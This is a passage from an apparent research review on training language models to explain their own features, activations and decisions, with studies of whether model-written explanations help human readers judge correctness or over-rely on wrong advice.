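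To score a description, another language model, the simulator, reads it and predicts where the feature will be active in a text. The score is the correlation between these predictions and the real activations. Suppose the activations for "We flew from Paris to Tokyo yesterday" are (0, 0, 0, 5, 0, 4, 0). Given the description "city names", the simulator might predict (0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0), which gives a correlation of 0.99. Given "verbs", it might predict (0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0), which gives −0.26.

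In a training example, v replaces a word in a question such as "What does v mean at layer 12?" The target is the feature's description in Neuronpedia, a public database of descriptions written by a language model. For 1,550 features left out of training, another language model rated how well the explainer's description matched Neuronpedia's. Li and colleagues also tested the explainers on complete activations, which none had learned to describe. The table gives results for features of Llama-3.1-8B, with scores multiplied by 100.

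| Explainer | Match with stored description | Simulator score, features | Simulator score, complete activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (the model itself) | 76.2 | 45.1 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.0 | 44.6 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 77.1 | 42.7 | 46.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, activations aligned first | 74.1 | 45.2 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, not aligned first | 63.9 | 39.5 | 12.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 40.6 | 21.1 |
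| Description of the most similar training feature | 58.5 | 33.7 | 38.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B without training, best of five attempts | 40.1 | 36.4 | 43.3 |

The trained copy of Llama-3.1-8B beats the two baselines in the last rows on every measure, so it did more than look up a similar feature. It also needed fewer examples than Qwen to get close to its final scores. With 0.8% of the training features, it reached 71% to 89% of its final scores, while Qwen reached 24% to 66% of its own.

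### What changes the output?

The other two kinds of question are about causes. One uses activation patching, which works like the neuron swaps in CAuSE but replaces a whole activation. Li and colleagues used pairs such as "Rome is the capital of" and "Paris is the capital of", each followed by a list of possible answers. They took an activation from the Paris run, put it in the same place in the Rome run, and recorded whether the answer changed from "Italy". The explainer receives the Rome text, the location and the inserted activation, and has to write whether the most likely output would change, for example to "France", or remain "Italy".

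The input ablation test adds a hint such as "Hint: The answer is B" to a multiple-choice question and compares the task model's answers with and without it. The explainer reads the question with the hint and predicts what the task model would answer without it. It receives no activation from the task model. The table shows how often the whole prediction was right, including the new answer.

| Task model | Explainer | Replaced activation | Removed hint |
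|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B | 64.0% | 83.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0% | 8.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | 48.6% | 63.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | 41.7% | 56.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-8B, untrained | 3.2% | 8.1% |

On both tasks, each model explained itself better than the other model did. The untrained models are a weak baseline. Untrained Qwen predicted that removing the hint would change its answer only 8.6% of the time, although the researchers had chosen examples so that the answer changed in roughly half of them.

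In the appendix, Li and colleagues report that when they trained Qwen without giving it the inserted activation, its accuracy on the patching task fell only from 64.0% to 59.9%. The explainer can therefore predict many outcomes from the text and the location alone. In the second of four blocks of layers, for example, the training data for Llama show that replacing the activation at the listed option that matched the original answer changed the output in 1,266 of 1,318 examples. This is a fact about Llama, but an explainer that learns it as a rule doesn't need to examine the particular activation.

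### Why does a model explain itself better?

Li and colleagues attribute the advantage to privileged access. They hypothesize that a model trained to explain its own computations can do so more accurately than other models trained to explain them. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, reply that the advantage follows from the architecture. A model already computes in its own representational space, so a copy of it can use an inserted activation directly, while another model has to learn to translate it into its own space.

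The results on features support this reply. Llama-3-8B, whose activations are very similar to Llama-3.1-8B's, described that model's features as well as Llama-3.1-8B itself did. Aligning the 70-billion-parameter model's activations with the smaller model's before training raised its score on complete activations from 12.6 to 33.8. When Gemma-2-9B was the task model, the best explainer was its instruction-tuned relative, whose descriptions averaged 57.1 out of 100 for similarity to the stored ones, compared with 43.5 for Gemma-2-9B's own. Li and colleagues also conclude that similar activations predict better explanations, so the disagreement is partly about what counts as "privileged access".

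Translation explains less of the results on hints, because the explainer receives only text. It also can't explain why Qwen predicted its own patching results better without the inserted activation than Llama predicted them with it (59.9% against 54.1%). A more likely explanation is self-simulation, in which the explainer works out how it would answer without the hint and reports the result. Singh and colleagues discuss self-simulation as a possible explanation for an earlier study of models that predict their own behaviour. They accept that it uses information an outside observer lacks, but they don't count it as introspection in their strong sense, because the model only has to answer a question and doesn't have to represent its own internal states as such.

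Two controls could distinguish between these accounts. Researchers could measure how much translation worsens the descriptions by applying a fixed random rotation to Llama's activations, which keeps all their information but changes their coordinates. They would then give Llama a trainable translation layer like Qwen's. If Llama's feature descriptions became as poor as Qwen's, translation would explain the gap. The other control would use two copies of one model, fine-tuned lightly so that they respond differently to hints while their activations stay similar. Each copy would learn to explain both. The copies should do equally well if a shared space is the whole advantage, but if they have privileged access, each should be better at explaining its own behaviour where the two differ.

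Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, came close to the second control. They trained Qwen3-8B on measurements of its original behaviour and penalised changes to that behaviour, but it still drifted slightly. For example, if the original model answered A with a hint and B without it, the training target is that removing the hint changes the answer. If the trained model now answers B both times, that target is out of date. Where the old and new facts differed, the model's explanation matched its new behaviour 79% of the time for hints, 82% for moral judgements of stories from Reddit and 63% for refusals, even though it had received no training examples about the new behaviour. Without the penalty, the explanations fitted the original model better.

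They then replaced activations in the hint task and measured how far each replacement moved the answer and the explanation towards those from another input:

effect = (patched score − original score) / (other input's score − original score)

If the original score is 2, the other input's score is 6 and the patched score is 5, the effect is 0.75. Across layers and positions, the effects on the answer and on the explanation correlated at 0.89, compared with 0.527 for the model trained without the penalty. This is good evidence that the explanation uses much of the same computation as the answer, because a shared coordinate system alone wouldn't produce this result.

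It doesn't settle whether the model introspects in the strong sense, since self-simulation would also reuse that computation. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) proposes testing whether a self-report is faithful by checking whether the decision and the report share computation. Singh and colleagues look for nearly the opposite, a monitoring process that researchers can separate from the one that produces the answer. If an experiment disabled the report but left the answer intact, the result would support introspection by Singh and colleagues' criterion and count against it under the shared-computation test.

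Studies of models without this training also disagree. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's own explanations helped observers predict its behaviour more than explanations from models in another family that had given the same answer. But Barez and colleagues cite a finding that models predict their own sampling temperature, the setting that controls randomness, no better than they predict another model's.

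### Constructing explanations from influential words

A measurement of which words matter can also supply training targets. Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, did this for Tulu-2, a pair of instruction-tuned models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. The tasks were judging the sentiment of social media posts, natural language inference on SNLI and sorting news headlines by topic. For each input x with prediction ŷ, they replaced one word w at a time with "[REDACTED]" and measured the loss of confidence:

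I(w) = p(ŷ | x) − p(ŷ | x without w)

Suppose the model gives "negative" a probability of 0.95 for "I hate waking up early" and 0.40 when "hate" is redacted. The influence of "hate" is 0.55. If no other word scores higher, it becomes the basis for explanations in three styles:

- **Attribution:** "hate"
- **Redaction:** "I [REDACTED] waking up early."
- **Counterfactual:** "I love waking up early."

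Tulu-2 itself generated the replacement word for the counterfactual. Doi and colleagues trained a separate model for each combination of style and task on 50,000 constructed explanations, plus 10,000 of Tulu-2's original training examples to limit forgetting. They counted an explanation as faithful if the corresponding edit changed the model's prediction. The table gives the share of the larger model's explanations that were faithful before and after training.

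| Style | Sentiment | Inference | News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | 14.0% → 25.5% | 17.7% → 29.9% | 18.5% → 28.1% |
| Redaction | 11.0% → 20.4% | 31.7% → 30.6% | 14.9% → 26.5% |
| Counterfactual | 30.3% → 59.5% | 24.3% → 19.2% | 4.9% → 41.7% |

Across both model sizes, training raised the score in 15 of 18 cases. Training on correct labels instead of explanations usually brought little or no gain. The scores look low partly because the test is strict. Removing the most influential word often isn't enough to reverse an answer, so an explanation can name the right word and still fail. Even the constructed attributions for sentiment changed only about a third of predictions.

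Some of the improvement carried over to other settings. Models trained to name one word also gave more faithful attributions when they could list several, and the larger model's score on sentiment rose from 23.4% to 43.5%. Training the larger model on attributions for sentiment improved its score by 7.2 points on inference and 4.4 on news. Redaction and counterfactual training mostly did not carry over to other tasks, but training in one style of explanation often helped with another. For example, a model that had learned to name "hate" also became better at rewriting the sentence to reverse the prediction.

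Doi and colleagues checked whether the models were just repeating a fixed list of words. After attribution training on sentiment, the larger model often named "not", "hate" and "love" for posts, but "Iraq", "Google" and "Stocks" for news, which rules out a fixed list. The model could still be relying on a general sense of which words matter for a topic, which it could learn equally well from another model's influential words. Swapping the two Tulu-2 models' training sets would test this.

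The training also changed the classifiers. Doi and colleagues report no significant loss of accuracy, but attribution training lowered the larger model's accuracy from 81.4% to 65.3% on inference and from 81.5% to 59.7% on news. A less certain classifier may change its answer more easily when a word is removed, which would raise the faithfulness score even if the explanations were no better. This is less of a concern for the sentiment results, where accuracy rose.

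### Guiding the explanation with measured importance

Sun's 2026 thesis brings together two other ways to use measurements. One gives the explainer the important words as guidance but still trains it to produce the human-written explanation. The other scores a model's own explanations and trains the model to prefer the high-scoring ones.

Yuan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Graph-Guided Textual Explanation Generation Framework*, took the first approach with a system called G-TEx. They trained T5 or BART to predict labels, then used the weights of one attention head in the last decoder layer to estimate which words, pairs of words or phrases mattered. A graph connects the important words, and an extra layer in a second copy of the model passes information along its connections. For a word with representation h, the layer computes

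h′ = f(W [h, average of the connected words' representations])

where f and W are a simple nonlinear function and a learned set of weights. If "digging" is (1, 0) and its only connection is to "sleeping", represented by (0, 1), the layer combines them as (1, 0, 0, 1) before applying W and f. This copy then learns to write the label and the human explanation.

Yuan and colleagues used Atanasova and colleagues' test, which inserts words that change the prediction and checks whether the explanation mentions them. The table shows the percentage of all inputs that failed, so lower is better.

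| Guidance | T5, e-SNLI | T5, ComVE | BART, e-SNLI | BART, ComVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.7 | 69.0 | 22.5 | 70.5 |
| Important words listed in the input | 14.7 | 68.9 | 24.5 | 68.8 |
| Graph of important words | 11.1 | 57.5 | 14.8 | 58.3 |
| Graph of word pairs | 11.0 | 76.9 | 15.7 | 68.1 |
| Graph of phrases | 10.1 | 76.4 | 14.6 | 63.8 |

The graph of important words helped in all four cases, and it helped more than listing the same words in the input. Pairs and phrases helped on e-SNLI but made T5 worse on ComVE. This fits Sun's conclusion that the benefits of such guidance depend on the model and task.

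The gains are weaker evidence of faithfulness than they seem. Explanations do better on the test by mentioning an influential word, and the graph makes important words more prominent to the explainer. The attention weights also come from the label-only model, but the user's answer and explanation come from the second copy, which may rely on different words. The training target is still a human sentence, so G-TEx can highlight "sleeping" without learning to write that the model ignored the premise.

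### Training on faithfulness scores

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, trained three language models on scores of their own reasoning. For each question, a model wrote several chains of thought. The researchers scored each one for faithfulness and kept the best, w, and the worst, l. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) then trains the model to make w more likely relative to l, compared with the probabilities p₀ before training:

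L = −log σ(β [log (p(w)/p₀(w)) − log (p(l)/p₀(l))])

Here σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the model responds. If w becomes twice as likely and l half as likely, the term in brackets equals ln 4, or about 1.39. With β = 0.1, the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.626.

One score, which Zaman and Srivastava also measured, is the drop in the answer's probability when dots replace the reasoning. A drop from 0.9 to 0.7 gives a score of 0.2. Other scores come from cutting the reasoning short, inserting a mistake or paraphrasing the first part. Parametric scores come from making the model unlearn the knowledge behind a reasoning step and checking whether its answer changes.

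The average gain was 0.020 with DPO and 0.013 with ordinary training on the best examples, for scores that mostly range from −1 to 1. Training on the parametric score improved the text-based scores in 47 of 55 comparisons, while training on one text-based score improved another in 96 of 144. After training to respond to inserted mistakes, models did worse on the paraphrasing test in 8 of 12 cases, perhaps because they became too sensitive to any change in the text. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that there is no gold standard for faithfulness, so they can show how training changes the scores but not which score measures faithfulness.

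Training on these scores can also change the model's behaviour instead of its description of that behaviour. In one example, a model chose "a spa trip" as a way to improve health but wrote in its reasoning that spas might not help. After training, it chose the same answer and cited the health benefits of rest. The reasoning now fits the answer, which could be because it describes the original process better, because the model has started to rely on it, or because the model has learned to write a more consistent justification.

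### What the measurements leave out

An explainer trained this way learns only the kinds of fact that someone has measured. Li and colleagues' explainer can predict the effect of removing a hint, but its training doesn't teach it to report that an answer depended on the order of the options. For classifier B, no training example can mention the water until someone thinks of changing it. Similarly, Ding and colleagues' fine-tuning on edited photographs taught the model only about the details the editor had changed.

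The explainer can also learn the measurement's errors. Li and colleagues examined 100 descriptions that had received the lowest rating and traced about 44% of them to poor labels in Neuronpedia. For example, the explainer correctly described one feature, which responded to phrases such as "rather than", as marking comparisons or contrasts, but the feature's label was about "computational or algorithmic processes". Training on many examples can average out scattered mistakes like this one, and Guo and colleagues found that their method tolerated random errors in the labels.

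Systematic errors are harder to avoid because every example repeats them. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) used DPO to make explanations agree with measurements of which input words mattered. It used 428,000 explanations of 85,000 decisions and two measurement methods, one based on LIME and the other on gradients. The gains carried over to new subject areas but not from one method to the other, because a model trained to agree with LIME had learned to pick out the words LIME scores as important.

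Even with accurate measurements, a trained explainer is worth having only if it saves effort. It can save effort in describing features, because the usual method searches many texts for examples and asks a language model to label them. It saves little when the question is whether a hint changed the task model's answer. A developer can delete the hint and run the task model again, which measures the effect directly and takes little more computation than asking the explainer.

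## Do the explanations help the people who read them?

A birdwatcher could use an explanation to judge whether a label is right, to learn which photographs the classifier tends to get wrong, or to identify more birds correctly with the classifier's help. High ratings don't show that an explanation helps with any of these. The birdwatchers' ranking of the 2016 sentences measured opinions, and automated simulatability scores use another model in place of a reader. To measure usefulness, researchers have to give people a task and check whether they do it better with the explanations than without them.

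### Judging whether an answer is right

Park and colleagues ran an early test of this kind in 2018. People saw an image, the correct answer and PJ-X's explanation, and guessed whether the model had answered correctly. The model was right in half of the cases, so random guessing would score 50%.

| What people received | VQA-X | ACT-X |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 57.5% | 51.5% |
| Explanation from a version trained on image descriptions | 66.5% | 72.5% |
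| Explanation from a version without an attention map | 61.5% | 76.5% |
| Full PJ-X, with text and attention map | 70.0% | 80.5% |

The researchers withheld the model's answer, but PJ-X's explanations can reveal it because the explainer receives it as an input. When PJ-X wrote that a man painting a house was pushing a vacuum cleaner, the sentence showed that its answer was wrong but not why it gave that answer. People shown only the model's answer could have scored perfectly. Leaks may also explain the larger gain on ACT-X, since many activities can be identified by the objects they involve.

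In ordinary use, people see the model's answer but don't know the correct one. *Believing without Seeing* (He, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025) tested a difficult version of this situation, in which people also couldn't see the image, like blind users of a visual assistant. The explanations came from general vision-language models, not from explainers trained to read another model's activations. In one example, a model was asked what time of day a photograph showed. It answered "noon", citing a clock and shadows that suggested the sun was at its highest, but the correct answer was "afternoon".

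He and colleagues added a quality score to each explanation. GPT-4o turned the explanation into yes-or-no questions about visual details and checked them against the image. Half of the details in the "noon" explanation matched the image, for a score of 0.50. A second score measured whether the explanation ruled out the other answers. A separate model estimated the probability that the explanation supported each answer, giving 0.98 for "noon", 0.72 for "afternoon" and 0.01 for "morning", so the second score for "noon" was 0.98 / (0.98 + 0.72 + 0.01), or 0.57. The product of the two scores was about 0.29, low enough to serve as a warning to the reader.

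Showing this product beside the explanation raised people's accuracy by 11.1 percentage points and lowered the rate at which they believed wrong answers by 15.4 points. Much of the help probably came from GPT-4o, which could see the image. The scores didn't work on questions that blind and low-vision people had asked about their own photographs, where GPT-4o's correct answers had slightly lower average scores than its wrong ones.

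### Predicting where the model will fail

Someone who relies on a model regularly also needs to know what it can and can't do. In *The Illusion of Competence*, Sieker, Junker and colleagues (2024) tested whether explanations reveal an obvious defect. They removed the colour from images before giving them to PJ-X, NLX-GPT and Uni-NLX, three models that learned to explain from example explanations and use internal image features. The 160 participants saw the images in colour and didn't know about the change. Half saw only the models' answers, and the other half also saw the explanations.

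The researchers chose questions that the models answered correctly in colour and incorrectly in greyscale. The table shows average ratings for the greyscale cases, on a scale from 1 to 5, without and with explanations.

| Explainer and images | Ability to recognise colours | Overall competence |
|---|---|---|
| PJ-X, photographs | 1.71 → 2.25 | 1.60 → 1.88 |
| NLX-GPT, photographs | 1.73 → 2.36 | 1.64 → 1.96 |
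| NLX-GPT, artificial scenes | 1.69 → 1.93 | 1.68 → 2.13 |
| Uni-NLX, artificial scenes | 1.84 → 2.27 | 1.91 → 2.21 |

Every answer behind these ratings was wrong, yet explanations raised every rating, including those for colour recognition. Higher ratings for other abilities could be deserved, because an explanation may show that the model recognised a shape. But the models had no colour information and guessed colours from the question or the rest of the scene, so the higher colour ratings were undeserved. For one greyscale picture of a summer landscape, NLX-GPT answered "fall" and wrote that "the trees are green and the grass is dry". The trees were green, so a reader would naturally conclude that the model could see colour. The ratings stayed low, so people noticed that something was wrong, but the explanations made the problem harder to identify.

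Two earlier studies had more encouraging results, mostly with other kinds of explanation. In *A Study on Multimodal and Interactive Explanations for Visual Question Answering*, Alipour, Schulze and colleagues (2020) asked 90 people to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, before they saw its answer. They split the participants into six groups of 15, including a control group that saw no explanations. People who saw explanations predicted better overall, but the improvement was statistically significant only when the model was wrong.

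One group received written explanations along with boxes around objects and a diagram of their relations, so the effect of the text alone is unknown. The system used the model's attention map to select the text from descriptions that people had already written for regions of the image, rather than producing it with a trained generator. Across the different kinds of explanation, people who rated an explanation as more helpful predicted better when the model was right and worse when it was wrong.

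Alipour, Ray and colleagues (2020), in *The Impact of Explanations on AI Competency Prediction in VQA*, used only attention maps as explanations. Participants ranked how well a model handled questions about actions, attributes, objects and counting. After about 100 questions, the correlation between their rankings and the model's real performance was 0.805 with maps and 0.757 without them. For a more accurate model, it was 0.921 with maps and 0.611 without them. Each group had only ten people, so differences between participants could explain some of the gap. The maps came directly from the answering models, and the results don't show that written explanations would help similarly.

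### Making a better joint decision

A person and a model can do better together if the person accepts the model's correct advice and overrules its mistakes. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, November 2026) found that an explanation can raise accuracy without helping people tell correct advice from mistakes. In the study, 240 people judged whether used-car prices were reasonable, with advice from GPT-5.1 that was right 75% of the time. Some participants also received GPT-5.1's written reasons.

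Participants were 61.8% accurate with the overall advice alone and 63.9% accurate when they also saw an explanation. Two other groups also received separate verdicts based on the photographs and the specifications. Of these, the group without explanations was 63.1% accurate and the group with them was 66.9% accurate. The average gain of about three points was statistically significant, but all four groups would have scored 75% by always following the advice.

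*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) studied fact-checking with 208 people. Qwen2.5-14B judged eight claims and got half of them wrong, and participants decided whether to use its verdict or do more research. One group received reasons for the verdict, another received reasons for the model's uncertainty, and a third received neither. Everyone could open the two documents the model used for its verdict.

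| Explanation | Followed correct advice, without → with | Followed wrong advice, without → with |
|---|---|---|
| Car prices, overall advice only (Mishra and colleagues) | 67.8% → 71.9% | 56.2% → 60.0% |
| Reasons for the verdict (Warren and colleagues) | 72.8% → 76.1% | 35.5% → 39.5% |
| Reasons for the uncertainty (Warren and colleagues) | 72.8% → 71.4% | 35.5% → 32.1% |

In the first two rows, people with explanations followed the model's advice more often, and the increase was about the same for correct and wrong advice. For car prices, this raised accuracy because most of the advice was correct. If GPT-5.1 had been right only half the time and people had followed it at the same rates, accuracy would have been about 56% with or without an explanation. The differences between groups in Warren and colleagues' study weren't statistically significant, so the study doesn't show that either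 kind of explanation changed how much people relied on the model.

*Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) tested explanations generated from a model's internal representations. The generator, trained on MIMIC-NLE, took a chest X-ray classifier's image features and predicted diagnosis as input. The 85 participants were doctors and medical students who could read chest X-rays but weren't specialist radiologists. Each judged 20 cases with no explanation, 20 with a heat map of influential regions, 20 with text and 20 with both. The classifier's diagnoses were right 70% of the time.

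Overall accuracy didn't differ significantly between the four conditions. People agreed with the diagnosis 67.3% of the time with text alone, compared with an average of 63.8% in the other conditions. When the diagnosis was wrong, their accuracy with text alone was 6.2 points lower than with a heat map alone and 7.3 points lower than with both. Participants nevertheless liked the text best. They thought the system with heat maps was 17% less accurate than the one with text, although both used the same classifier and were equally accurate.

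People can also use a model's text to answer questions they find hard. *Are Machine Rationales (Not) Useful to Humans?* had crowd workers answer a question, read a model's explanation and answer again. The explanations came from two versions of T5, fine-tuned to answer and explain, and from GPT-3, prompted with six examples. On questions such as whether Al Capone could have read works from the Harlem Renaissance, 18% of the explanations led people to correct a wrong answer. After another 35%, the final answer was wrong, but this includes people who were wrong from the start, so it doesn't measure harm. A more accurate model didn't necessarily help people more. T5-large answered the most questions correctly, but only 15% of its explanations were useful, compared with 18% for the larger T5-3B and 20% for GPT-3.

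### Why a fluent explanation of a wrong answer can do harm

An explainer that receives a wrong label tends to generate text that supports it, as the 2016 system did when it misclassified an albatross as a cactus wren. A reader without the image or the expertise may be unable to check the explanation.

How much an explanation should change a reader's mind depends on how often equally convincing text accompanies wrong answers. Suppose a model is right 70% of the time and gives a convincing explanation for 90% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. After reading a convincing explanation, the chance that the answer is right is

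0.7 × 0.9 / (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.8) = 0.72

The explanation raises the chance that the answer is right by only two percentage points. If only 30% of wrong answers came with convincing text, that chance would be 0.88. Training an explainer to write more fluently can therefore make its text less informative, because wrong answers then come with text as convincing as the text for right ones.

Many readers seem to treat a good explanation as stronger evidence than it is. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites a study in which people took the mere presence of explanations as a sign of competence. It also describes a neuroradiology study in which detailed, fluent text from GPT-4 led people to defer to wrong recommendations.

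Accurate details can make readers more likely to accept a wrong diagnosis. In the chest X-ray study, three radiologists rated the facts in each explanation separately from the diagnosis. When the diagnosis was wrong but the text was relatively accurate, participants were 10.1% more likely to agree with the diagnosis than when they had no explanation. An explanation can correctly describe a shadow on the lung and still attribute it to the wrong disease. Errors in the text can help in such cases by giving the reader a reason to doubt the diagnosis. Checking an explanation's facts is therefore not enough to make it safe to rely on.

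### What reduced the harm

Adding a heat map to the text helped the clinicians reject wrong diagnoses. The combination worked best when accurate explanations accompanied right diagnoses and inaccurate ones accompanied wrong diagnoses. In those cases, the clinicians' accuracy was 6.3 points higher than with no explanation and 7.1 points higher than with text alone. When these pairings were reversed, the combination lowered their accuracy by an estimated 3.9 points, though this was not quite statistically significant. The clinicians couldn't know which kind of case they had, and the two effects roughly cancelled out over the whole study.

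Easy access to the evidence may also help. Warren and colleagues placed the source documents beside the verdict, and all but three of their 208 participants opened at least one. Participants reported using the evidence more often than anything else, and some used it to find errors in the model's reasoning. But written explanations discouraged checking. 83% of people opened all the documents when they saw no explanation, compared with 57% when they saw reasons for the verdict and 55% when they saw reasons for the uncertainty.

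More information about the model's judgement doesn't always help. When Mishra and colleagues showed participants one verdict based on photographs of a car and another based on its specifications, participants corrected 35.8% of the model's errors, down from 41.9% without the separate verdicts. Participants took agreement between the two verdicts as a sign that the advice was right, but the researchers had chosen the cars so that the advice was equally accurate whether or not the verdicts agreed.

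Expertise offers some protection against relying too much on an AI. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) describes dermatology experiments by Xu and colleagues in which lay people who were given explanations relied too much on the AI, while experienced physicians were better at resisting wrong advice. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) cites a study by Senoner and colleagues in which heat maps helped experts follow correct predictions and overrule wrong ones. That result supports explanations in general, but it doesn't concern written ones.

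Researchers can also train directly for usefulness. *Are Machine Rationales (Not) Useful to Humans?* rewarded T5-large when its explanation of one question helped another language model answer related questions. The share of explanations that corrected a person's answer rose from 15.1% to 17.0%, and the share followed by a wrong answer fell from 44.1% to 40.2%. The model's own accuracy fell from 67.0% to 65.1%. The rise in useful explanations amounts to about nine of the roughly 460 test questions, which could easily be chance. The reward correlated only weakly (0.23) with usefulness to people, so a better substitute for human readers might produce a larger gain.
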